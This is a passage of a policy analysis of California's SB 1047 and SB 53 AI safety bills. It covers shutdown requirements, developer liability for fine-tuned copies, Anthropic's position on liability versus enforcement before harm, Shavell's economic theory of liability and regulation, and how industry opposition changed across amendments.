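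The June 5 text tried to solve this with an exception for models that people obtained under licences they hadn't individually negotiated. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exceptions hard to interpret, and the committee replaced them with a shorter definition. The committee then reassured the open-source community that the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch", and explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model rather than the model itself.

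Wiener called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading" in his July 1 letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that the amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown requirement ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the new text mentioned the developer's control only for derivatives, not for covered models themselves.

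Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording, but the gap mattered less than the firm claimed. The bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy needed a shutdown capability only if the developer controlled it. The final bill removed the remaining doubt by adding "controlled by a developer" to the line on covered models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only two amended texts after the firm's letter, dated August 19 and August 22, so the legislature must have added the phrase in one of them.

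### Switching off your own model, or losing someone else's

Critics still objected to a kill switch in August. On August 7, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned Wiener in a letter that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model "if the developer could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Two days later, CalChamber (2024) quoted Fei-Fei Li's concern that a kill switch would discourage students and researchers who study open-weight models.

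In his August 11 reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) repeated that a developer would no longer be responsible for shutting down a model after publishing it. He was right about this, and Li's students could have kept using any copy they had downloaded.

A developer might worry about having to shut down its own model, while a start-up might worry about losing access to someone else's. Much of the confusion came from treating these two fears as one.

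Developers' worry about shutdown seems modest. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop those servers, and the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the bill did not prescribe a method. Andreessen Horowitz warned that hackers could exploit kill switches just like encryption backdoors. That is a good argument against hidden shutdown code inside a model, but the bill didn't require any. The bill would have required a developer to consider, before shutting a model down, whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

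A start-up that used a model through the developer's online service had better reason to worry. As Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, it could suddenly lose access if the attorney general obtained an order to shut the model down. The developer could already withdraw the model for commercial reasons, but the bill would have added another way for the start-up to lose it. A start-up that had downloaded the model would have been safer, although a cloud company's separate shutdown duty might have affected it if it rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Lofgren raised her concern in a passage about open-source models, but it applies mainly to models that developers keep on their own servers.

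Start-ups also feared that large companies would stop publishing their models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described opponents' fear that companies like Meta would do so to reduce their liability. Start-ups that couldn't afford to train a model from scratch would then have nothing to build on. Engine, a nonprofit that lobbies for start-ups, explained in an August letter that open models spare start-ups the expensive part of development so they can concentrate on fine-tuning. Limiting the shutdown rule to models under the developer's control did not address this fear, because the fear came from the rule on modified copies.

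### A $50,000 fine-tune of a published model

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model, tests it, and publishes the weights. A stranger then spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy to remove its refusals and add information about nerve agents. Someone uses that copy in an attack that kills dozens of people.

Under SB 1047, the company would have had no duty to shut down the copy, because the copy was outside its control. The stranger would have had no duties under the bill either, because his fine-tune would have been far too small to make him a developer. Other laws would still have applied to him.

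A model's original developer would have had to account for modified copies in its tests and safeguards. The California Legislature's final text would have banned releasing a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk.

In a lawsuit, the state would probably have argued that a careful company would have tried a similar fine-tune before publishing the model. A company that had done so and found nothing alarming would have had a good defence. If it had found that a cheap fine-tune produced competent advice on nerve agents, it could have retrained the model without the relevant data or kept the weights private. The developer of a closed model would have had more choices, such as offering the model to the public while watching for suspicious requests.

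Both the compliance duty and the liability therefore troubled publishers of open models. The ban on release would have applied before anyone was hurt, even if the legislature had removed damages from the bill. If it had removed only the ban, a publisher could still have faced claims over copies it had no way to fix.

### The oddity in the final definition

Read literally, the final definition of a covered model derivative excluded a copy that a stranger had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The drafters presumably meant to include fine-tunes below either the cost limit or the limit on operations, since the bill's supporters said responsibility moved to the person doing the fine-tuning at $10 million.

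Gandhi made that claim in *Setting the Record Straight*, in reply to House Democrats in August, but the bill's text doesn't quite support him. According to Understanding AI, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, so the 3×10^25 needed to become a developer would have cost about $30 million. A $20 million fine-tune would have used only about 2×10^25. The original company would have kept its duties for that copy, even though the fine-tune cost twice Gandhi's figure.

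Cheaper computing would have made the definition even stranger. If prices fell by two-thirds, 3×10^25 operations would cost $10 million, and any fine-tune that cost more would exceed the limit on operations.

A developer would have been unwise to rely on this mistake. The stranger's copy might still have counted as a derivative if he had combined it with other software, which the definition listed separately. The rules on testing also covered "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, however much it cost. And the state could have argued that publishing the original model had materially enabled the attack.

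### What the developers of open models wanted

In July 2024, Meta's published models were below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Its largest, with 405 billion parameters, had taken 3.8×10^25 operations to train, but Understanding AI wrote that the next generation might well exceed the threshold. Meta therefore had reason to consider how the bill would affect its future releases.

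In a June letter, Meta's Rob Sherman wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also argued that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. *Big Tech and the little guy* reported that he complained developers would be liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, which would discourage them from publishing models. His objections to the compliance duty and to liability both depended partly on Meta's lack of control over models after release.

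Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made a similar argument on August 8. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models. The three organizations compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who can't guarantee that nobody will use the program to write a ransom note. The comparison is a good objection to requiring guarantees, but it fits SB 1047 less well, because the bill covered only catastrophes that a model caused or materially enabled, and a ransom note is easy to write without a word processor.

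They objected more specifically that developers would have to identify tests that could give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives as well as the original model. The legislature replaced that standard with reasonable care later that month but kept the duty to consider derivatives. Mozilla (2024) was still warning of serious harm to open source on August 30, after the bill had passed.

The AI Alliance had proposed a clearer limit, under which duties would apply only where developers had control, with specific exceptions for open-source models. The legislature accepted this limit for shutdown but not for derivatives. If it had accepted the limit for both, a company could have ended its responsibility for a dangerous model by publishing it. That would have given companies an incentive to publish such models, even though nobody can reverse the release.

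Lofgren thought the evidence didn't justify such caution. She cited a July 2024 report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed. He told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped companies, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

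That answer is persuasive if the model could help kill many people. It is weaker for a model that helps attackers break into computer systems but helps defenders even more. Understanding AI doubted whether a company could rely on such benefits in court. The final bill's list of factors for judging reasonable care didn't mention benefits, though it left courts free to consider other factors. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised Meta against publishing a model even if it would have done more good than harm.

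### Open and modified models under the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't require developers to build a shutdown capability before training. The European Commission can request a recall, but that would have little effect on weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The Act's exemption for open-source models is of limited use to frontier developers because it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model exceeded the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the law would presume it belonged to the strictest class. The same model was well below the threshold in SB 1047.

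The two laws also differ on when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. That threshold is about 3.3×10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26, which is close to California's figure, and about 3.3×10^26 for a model trained with 10^27, which is eleven times California's figure. The European test has no cost condition, so it avoids the problem with the $10 million clause.

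The stranger with $50,000 would also fall far below the European limit. The Act has no separate rule on derivatives, but Article 55 requires the original provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's use. The Commission could argue that this duty covers the foreseeable use of modified copies. If so, a company that publishes a frontier model in Europe has much the same difficulty with testing and safeguards as it would have had in California, although California's bill would also have let the state sue for damages.

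## Why did Anthropic prefer liability to enforcement before harm?

Anthropic is the strongest counterexample to the claim that liability drove the industry's opposition to SB 1047. In July 2024 it refused to support the bill as written, but it wanted developers to be liable for catastrophes. Its main objection was that the state could penalise a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, and before anyone knew which precautions worked.

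### What the state could enforce in the early bill

The limited duty exemption in early versions of SB 1047 spared developers most of the bill's duties if they could reasonably rule out that a model had a hazardous capability. Under the April 16 text, they also had to rule out that the model came close to having one. They could claim the exemption before training the model or after testing the finished model.

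Developers can't test a model before they train it, so the bill let them compare a planned model with an existing one. To qualify for an exemption, the planned model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. The existing model had to be either already exempt or outside the bill's scope and clearly without hazardous capabilities. That might have helped a company that was catching up with its rivals. A company planning the most capable model in the world would have had nothing suitable to compare it with, so it would have had to accept the full duties at least until it had trained and tested the model.

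The legislature dropped the exemption in June, but a developer's safety protocol still had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The draft published by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". If a company runs every test known to researchers but the tests are crude, it has arguably taken reasonable care, because a careful company could have done no more, but it would find it harder to argue that the tests provide reasonable assurance.

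Developers also had to certify some of their claims under penalty of perjury, the crime of knowingly swearing to something false. Under the April text, a developer that claimed an exemption had to certify its reasons. A developer without an exemption had to send a certification every year, in which a senior officer estimated the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the safety protocol would fail. Swearing to such estimates is harder than swearing that a test took place, even though an honest mistake isn't perjury.

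These certifications would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. In April, the bill required developers without an exemption to implement the division's guidance. The June amendments only required them to "consider" it, but gave the division other powers. From 2027, it could have changed the computing thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division before releasing a model. The committee acknowledged that the division would therefore influence who had to comply and how strictly. It proposed a five-member board to supervise the division, with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community.

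In both the April and June texts, the attorney general could seek fines of 10% or 30% of a model's development cost without showing harm or imminent risk. But a court could order a developer to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The final bill instead required harm or imminent risk for the largest fines but not for injunctions.

### Anthropic's argument in July

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it thought companies lacked adequate incentives to manage that risk. It supported what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it effective.

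Anthropic drew on its own experience to argue against stricter enforcement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such plan in the industry, calls for stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a risk threshold. The company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that best practice still needed research and that the state might choose the wrong rules. Developers would then spend money on measures that didn't reduce the risk, and the industry might get stuck with them.

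Anthropic proposed that each developer write and publish its own protocol, and that the state neither prescribe nor enforce the contents. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Suppose a developer's protocol doesn't test whether a model can help with biological weapons, although all its rivals run such a test. The July bill would have let the state sue as soon as it learned of the gap. Anthropic's plan would normally have made the state wait for an attack, after which the missing test would have counted against the developer in court.

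Unlike the trade associations, Anthropic thought developers should sometimes have to answer for a stranger's misuse of their models. It agreed that a laptop manufacturer isn't responsible for a terrorist who uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

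The table lists the main changes Anthropic requested.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm | Allow them only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, for false statements about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk | Enforcement before harm |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Enforcement before harm |
| Perjury | Remove the term and any mention of criminal penalties | Compliance duties |
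| Incident reports | Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours | Compliance duties |
| Test procedures | Require less precision, and don't insist that outsiders can repeat every test | Compliance duties |
| Cloud customer checks | Delete them | Compliance duties |
| Uniform prices for models and computing power | Delete the rule | Compliance duties |
| Whistleblowers | Protect only employees, and only for reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol | Both |
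| Deletion of a model | Let the developer keep a few highly secure copies | Both |
| Fine-tuned models | Treat one as new only if fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Both |
| Critical harm | Exclude authorised US military and intelligence operations, and delete the catch-all category | Both |
| Reasonable care | Let courts consider the quality of the protocol after a catastrophe | Liability |

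Most of the requests in Anthropic's letter would have weakened compliance duties or their enforcement. The exclusion for military operations would also have removed some liability, but Anthropic didn't ask the legislature to delete or cap damages. A company that mainly feared a large judgment would probably have asked for that in a letter with this many demands.

The letter also served Anthropic's interests. If courts compared companies' protocols after a catastrophe, a company that had worked on its protocol for longer than its rivals could expect to compare well. Anthropic was also bargaining, since it promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes it requested.

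Anthropic blamed much of the wider opposition on provisions that had little to do with the core safety requirements, such as the pricing rules. This was one company's view, and it doesn't explain why the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition put liability for misuse first in its later letters.

Anthropic's request for 15 days to report an incident is harder to defend than its request for flexible protocols. It argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident, which is a real problem if the same engineers have to secure a network and write a detailed report. But a short first notice followed by a full report would have reduced that burden and let the state warn other developers sooner. The EU's Code of Practice later adopted this approach.

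### The August letter

In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it wasn't certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden, and it counted liability under the bill as a benefit because it gave developers a reason to write effective protocols.

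Anthropic's remaining objections were mostly to compliance duties and their enforcement. Besides injunctions, it worried about the annual audits. Auditors had to follow the state's rules and check compliance with every requirement in the bill, including those that depended on reasonable care. They might therefore end up deciding which safeguards were reasonable, with the state influencing the decision. Anthropic found the wording ambiguous, though it didn't expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement before harm.

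Anthropic's objection to prescriptive rules was also partly about timing. In the letter, it suggested that such rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the AI industry had established better practices, as aircraft and car makers already had.

### Shavell's theory

Anthropic's position was close to one side of an old argument in the economics of law. Shavell identified four factors in his 1984 article on liability and safety regulation that determine which of the two controls a risk better for society: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

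Anthropic's case rested mainly on the premise that a developer understands its model better than any official does. If so, liability lets the developer choose its precautions, while a uniform rule is more likely to demand too much from one developer and too little from another. But a regulator may know things that a developer doesn't. A government might have intelligence about a group trying to make a nerve agent, or learn from one company's incident report about a weakness that its rivals share.

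The case for regulation is stronger when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, because it has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. The case is also stronger when the company might escape a lawsuit. For example, if an attacker destroys his computer, investigators may never find out which model he used or whether it made a difference.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than enforcement before harm, because courts become involved only after harm, while a regulator has to read reports and inspect companies every year even if nothing goes wrong. The saving is smaller for frontier AI than for an industry like restaurants, because very few companies train models expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover.

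Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into mathematical form. A company spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If an accident would do harm *h*, society does best when the company minimises

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that owns *y*, and has a probability *q* of facing a lawsuit after an accident, instead minimises

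*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If the lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the company spends too little on care.

A regulator in this model can't observe how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, and the best single standard is $86.12 of spending on care. That is the right amount for a party that would cause $55,000 of harm, but too much for safer parties and too little for more dangerous ones. Liability does better than this standard if each party has $70,000 in assets and faces a 65% chance of a lawsuit, but worse if each has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance.

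Shavell's main conclusion is that society usually benefits from using both liability and regulation. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous parties do more than the minimum. Anthropic's proposal had this structure, but its minimum was very low. It would have required a company to have a protocol and follow it, whatever the protocol contained.

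### A catastrophe that costs more than the company owns

Suppose a developer's model has a 10 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that does $50 billion of damage. A safety programme costing $10 million a year would cut that chance to 6 in 10,000. The programme would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year, twice its cost, so society would be better off if the developer paid for it.

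Even if it were certain to lose in court, a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so the programme saves it only $2 million a year in expected damages. If it cares only about money, it will skip the programme. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for the whole catastrophe and would save $20 million a year, so it would buy the programme.

The richer developer's incentive depends on the victims' chance of winning their lawsuit. If that chance were only 40%, the programme would save the developer $8 million a year, less than the programme costs. Liability alone would then give neither company a financial reason to run the programme.

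A rule requiring the programme would solve the problem if the regulator chose the right one. Suppose the regulator instead required a $10 million test that cut the yearly risk by only 1 in 100,000. The test would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so most of the money would be wasted. Anthropic feared this kind of mistake, but it has to be weighed against the expected harm from a company choosing to do nothing.

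Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that for companies with considerable assets, this problem really matters only in large catastrophes, which were the concern of SB 1047. For young companies, much smaller harms can be enough to cause it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem particularly acute among providers of AI legal services, many of which are start-ups with limited funds.

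One remedy is to require insurance. If the $5 billion developer had to insure against the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be $50 million a year without the safety programme and $30 million with it, a saving of twice the programme's cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that the law must make this insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay. It also reports strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof companies take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

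This works only if the premium reflects the developer's safety practices and insurers are willing to offer enough cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the rules for nuclear power, so that the developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap. The cap would make the risk easier to insure. It could also encourage carelessness, but the paper argues that insolvency already limits what a company pays. That is true of the $5 billion developer, but a $5 billion cap would greatly weaken the $100 billion developer's incentive to be careful.

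SB 1047 didn't require developers to carry insurance. In its August letter, Anthropic mentioned regulating insurance, along with stronger liability, as a possible way to encourage effective safety plans.

### Which developers should prefer which rule?

Shavell's theory is about what is best for society, which can be the opposite of what is best for a company. A rule requiring the safety programme would cost the $5 billion developer $10 million a year. Under liability alone, it would skip the programme and face expected damages of $5 million. It should therefore prefer liability, because liability is too weak to make it run the programme.

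The $100 billion developer would also pay $10 million under the rule. Under liability alone, it would face $40 million in total: $10 million for the programme and $30 million in expected damages. It should therefore prefer the rule, as long as compliance would protect it from lawsuits. SB 1047 offered no such protection, so the richest developers had reason to dislike both its compliance duties and its liability provisions.

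Anthropic's preference for liability fits this pattern, because in 2024 it had less money than Google or Meta and more confidence in its own safety plan. That doesn't show that its arguments were insincere, since a company can believe that regulators would choose badly and also benefit if the legislature agrees.

A developer's preference for liability also depends on its beliefs about the risk. A developer that thinks catastrophe is practically impossible will expect to pay almost nothing in liability, but will resent every test it has to run. Anthropic presented this as an advantage of its plan, since sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in.

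The preferences of open-weight developers are harder to predict. They can't fix a model after releasing it, which gives them reason to fear liability. But someone who runs a copy on their own machine leaves no records with the developer, so victims may struggle to prove that the model contributed to the harm. A developer that expects such claims to fail might prefer liability to a rule that could block the release.

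### Does liability come too late?

One objection to Anthropic's plan is that damages can't undo deaths. Liability can still deter carelessness beforehand, but only if developers fear a judgment enough. A developer that underestimates the danger will take too little care, even if it could pay all the damages. Anthropic wrote that such developers would be acting "at their own peril", but much of the harm would fall on other people.

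*Catastrophic Liability* concedes that tort law can't prevent every harm because it acts after the event, and concludes that tort law needs support from regulation. Regulation is needed most if the first serious accident is enormous. Car makers and their insurers have learned from many separate crashes. If AI developers had no smaller disasters to learn from, they would have to guess what courts expected of them, and the first judgment might bankrupt a developer before it could improve.

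Anthropic's own timetable strengthens the objection. In August 2024 the company predicted that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years and that prescriptive rules might become sensible in two to three, so the misuse could have come before the rules.

Anthropic's plan allowed the state to act against an imminent catastrophic risk, but several of the company's other requests would have made such a risk harder for the state to discover. The Frontier Model Division would no longer have received safety protocols and certifications, and incident reports could have arrived up to 12 days later. The bill would not have protected an employee who warned the attorney general about a model they believed was dangerous if the company had followed its protocol and told the truth about it.

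## Did opposition fall when the disputed provisions were removed?

If liability caused the opposition to SB 1047, removing it should have reduced that opposition, and changing other provisions should have made little difference. Two sets of changes allow a rough test. In August 2024 the legislature cut back the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before any harm occurred, but kept the state's right to damages. Anthropic softened its position after these amendments, while most other opponents did not. In 2025 Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, without damages or a duty of reasonable care. It had fewer and more polite opponents, but they still asked for cuts, and most of the cuts they got were to compliance duties.

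### SB 1047 from April to August 2024

The table lists the amendments that bear most directly on the opponents' complaints.

| Date in 2024 | Main changes | Mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| April | Made the test for lighter duties optional; expressly allowed punitive damages | Compliance duties and liability |
| June 5 | Excused developers from shutting down some copies that other people held | Compliance duties |
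| June 18 | Deleted the lighter-duty exemption, so every covered developer needed a safety protocol; added audits from 2028 | Compliance duties |
| By July 3 | Based fines on computing costs instead of all development costs | Penalties |
| August 15 | Limited developers' fines to cases of harm or imminent risk; replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care; dropped perjury, uniform prices and the Frontier Model Division | Mostly enforcement before harm |
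| August 19 and 22 | Put the August 15 changes into the text; limited shutdown to models the developer controlled | Compliance duties |

Some of these amendments made the bill stricter. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said its changes both strengthened and clarified the bill. The final text required audits from 2026, two years earlier than the June version. The August changes also required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions. Earlier drafts had only required developers to send these documents to the state. Calvin notes that the Board of Frontier Models, which was to supervise the abolished division, was kept and grew from five members to nine.

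The August 15 package was the largest concession. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought it weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. The bill did pass, but support had shrunk since the spring, both in committee and on the floor. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that no member of the privacy committee voted against it in June, while FastDemocracy shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it 11 to 3 on August 15. These votes are only indirect evidence of companies' views, though legislators had heard from a great many companies by then.

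### Who moved after August 15

The next table compares what opponents said before and after the August 15 amendments.

| Opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 23: would support the bill only if the legislature made all its changes | August 21: benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Chamber coalition | Opposed from March | August 23: still strongly opposed; September 6: asked for a veto |
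| NVCA | August 6: opposed | September 6: signed the coalition's request for a veto |
| SIIA | Signed the coalition's spring letters | August 30: asked for a veto |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against the bill or belonged to associations that did | Late August: wanted federal regulation instead |
| Mozilla | August 8: objected | August 30: warned of serious harm to open source |

Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz set out their main objections in June and early August, so those letters can't show whether the amendments changed their minds. OpenAI's letter can, because it came after Wiener had announced the changes. techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature* dates it to the week before the Assembly vote.

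Anthropic's change of position is unsurprising, because several of the August amendments came from its recommendations, according to Consumer Watchdog, which cited TechCrunch. The amendments dealt mainly with the state's power to punish developers before harm occurred, which was Anthropic's main complaint. They did not change the damages clause or most of the responsibility for modified copies. A company concerned mainly with liability would therefore have had little reason to change its position.

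The Chamber coalition's behaviour fits that description. The California Chamber of Commerce put liability first in its August 23 alert and wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

But in the same alert, the coalition also attacked the shutdown rule and the cloud checks, compliance duties that survived the amendments, and called for a national approach, which no amendment could have provided. It might have stayed opposed for any of these reasons. It also had only eight days to respond, and an alert that many associations sign is slow to change. If perjury, the new state office or fines without harm had been its main concern, the coalition should have softened at least a little after the August amendments. Its continued opposition therefore suggests that none of these was its main concern, but is weaker evidence of what was.

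### What Newsom objected to

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill on September 29, 2024 differed from those in most of the letters. He criticised the bill for regulating only the largest and most expensive models, in a veto message quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

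His other main objection was that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

None of this is an objection to liability. Newsom wrote that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors" and that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected one of the opponents' most common arguments, that the state should leave the subject to Congress, saying a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

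One of his points did match the Chamber coalition's. In its August alert, the coalition had complained that the bill judged models by computing power and cost instead of capability, and would leave cheaper dangerous models unchecked. The coalition may have influenced him, or both may have noticed the same weakness independently.

A governor may prefer to give a public reason for a veto that offends nobody, and Newsom's later conduct suggests that SB 1047's scope wasn't decisive. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so it depended even more on size. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to industry pressure, which would explain why he could accept a similar scope once companies were complaining less.

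### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 is the closest thing to an experiment in removing liability, but it removed a good deal else at the same time.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for the state | Yes, without a cap | No |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
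| Cloud customer checks | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required for large developers |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including near misses | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger; mostly after harm |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30%; needs harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation; needs no harm |

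Six provisions in the table were removed entirely, and four of those are compliance duties or depend on them. A fall in opposition could come from removing the damages clause, the release ban, the cloud checks, or all of them together.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own plan, even if nobody is hurt. The maximum fine is much lower than under SB 1047, but the state can act sooner. If companies objected in principle to enforcement before harm occurs, they should have objected to SB 53 too.

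The fine in SB 53 punishes a failure to publish, report or follow a plan. The San Francisco Public Press treated it as the price of deaths when it calculated that the new maximum came to $20,000 per life in a disaster that killed 50 people. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims, and Transformer points out that the published safety plans could help them in court. A company worried about lawsuits therefore still had some reason to dislike SB 53.

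### Who supported SB 53 and who didn't

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 publicly. Anthropic (2025) announced its support on September 8, three days after the last major cuts to the bill. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and didn't mention liability. The bill closely resembled the compliance half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, and Anthropic had advised Wiener's office on technical matters, so it was partly endorsing its own suggestions.

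OpenAI asked Newsom in August to treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. Google took no public position. Meta set up a political committee to oppose AI regulation.

Six trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 also took a formal position on SB 53.

| Association | SB 1047 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
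| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Opposed |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Opposed | Opposed |

Half of them had therefore softened their opposition. The total number of opponents fell much further. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition to SB 1047, while the committee's September list for SB 53 has nine, including those that only wanted amendments.

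The comparison of totals exaggerates the change. SB 1047 also had nine listed opponents in its second month, and the long list built up over the summer. SB 53 gained its main rules for developers in July 2025 and passed in September, so its opponents had much less time to recruit allies. Its list grew from six in July to nine in September, although the legislature was weakening the bill for much of that time. The new opponents may have been reacting to stricter rules that the committee added in July, such as the audits.

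Opponents' arguments had changed too. In 2024 they had published open letters about developers going to jail. According to Transformer, they now complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in private meetings in Wiener's office.

Some complaints continued after the provisions that caused them were removed. In a July letter, the Chamber of Progress attacked SB 53 for using a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 53 never had such a threshold, although SB 1047 did. The $100 million test in SB 53, added that month, applied to a company's annual revenue.

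### What the Chamber coalition asked for, and what it got

The coalition's letters on SB 53 allow a more detailed test, because the coalition wrote once in July and again after the September 5 amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced much of the first letter in its July analysis. The table lists the coalition's main requests and what had happened to each by September.

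| Request in July 2025 | Result by September |
|---|---|
| Define "frontier" models | Met |
| Remove the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Met |
| Merge overlapping definitions of risk | Met in part |
| Require less detail in published safety plans | Met |
| Accept existing model cards as transparency reports | Met |
| Don't classify contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Met; contractors lost their protection entirely |
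| Punish only intentional or reckless false statements | Met in part; the bill exempted reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Free developers from responsibility for other people's modifications | Not met |
| Regulate by a model's risk, not its developer's size | Not met; the revenue threshold rose |
| Allow 60 days to fix a violation | Not met |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents | Not met, though developers could amend their reports |

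The legislature met seven of these eleven requests at least in part, and it went further on contractors than the coalition had asked. The coalition thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but didn't change its formal position.

The coalition's letters still mentioned liability. In July it welcomed the bill's approach to "transparency and liability" compared with SB 1047, then said that developers should not be "held liable" for changes other people made to their models. SB 53 gave the state no right to damages for such changes. By September the coalition had reworded the request to ask for limits on a developer's "obligations". The objection was much the same in both years, but in 2024 a developer risked paying for a catastrophe, while in 2025 it risked having to report an incident involving someone else's version of its model. This suggests that the coalition objected to developers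 being responsible for other people's actions even when little money was at stake.

The September letter also called the $1 million maximum fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error". The maximum had been $10 million a few weeks earlier. For a company with $500 million of revenue, the smallest subject to the main duties, the maximum fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

The coalition had a better argument about the time allowed to fix mistakes. In July the committee had proposed several levels of penalty, with a 30-day grace period for minor violations that the developer hadn't known about. The later amendments replaced these levels with a single maximum penalty and dropped the grace period. A developer that accidentally filed a report late was therefore less at risk of a huge fine but more at risk of a small one.

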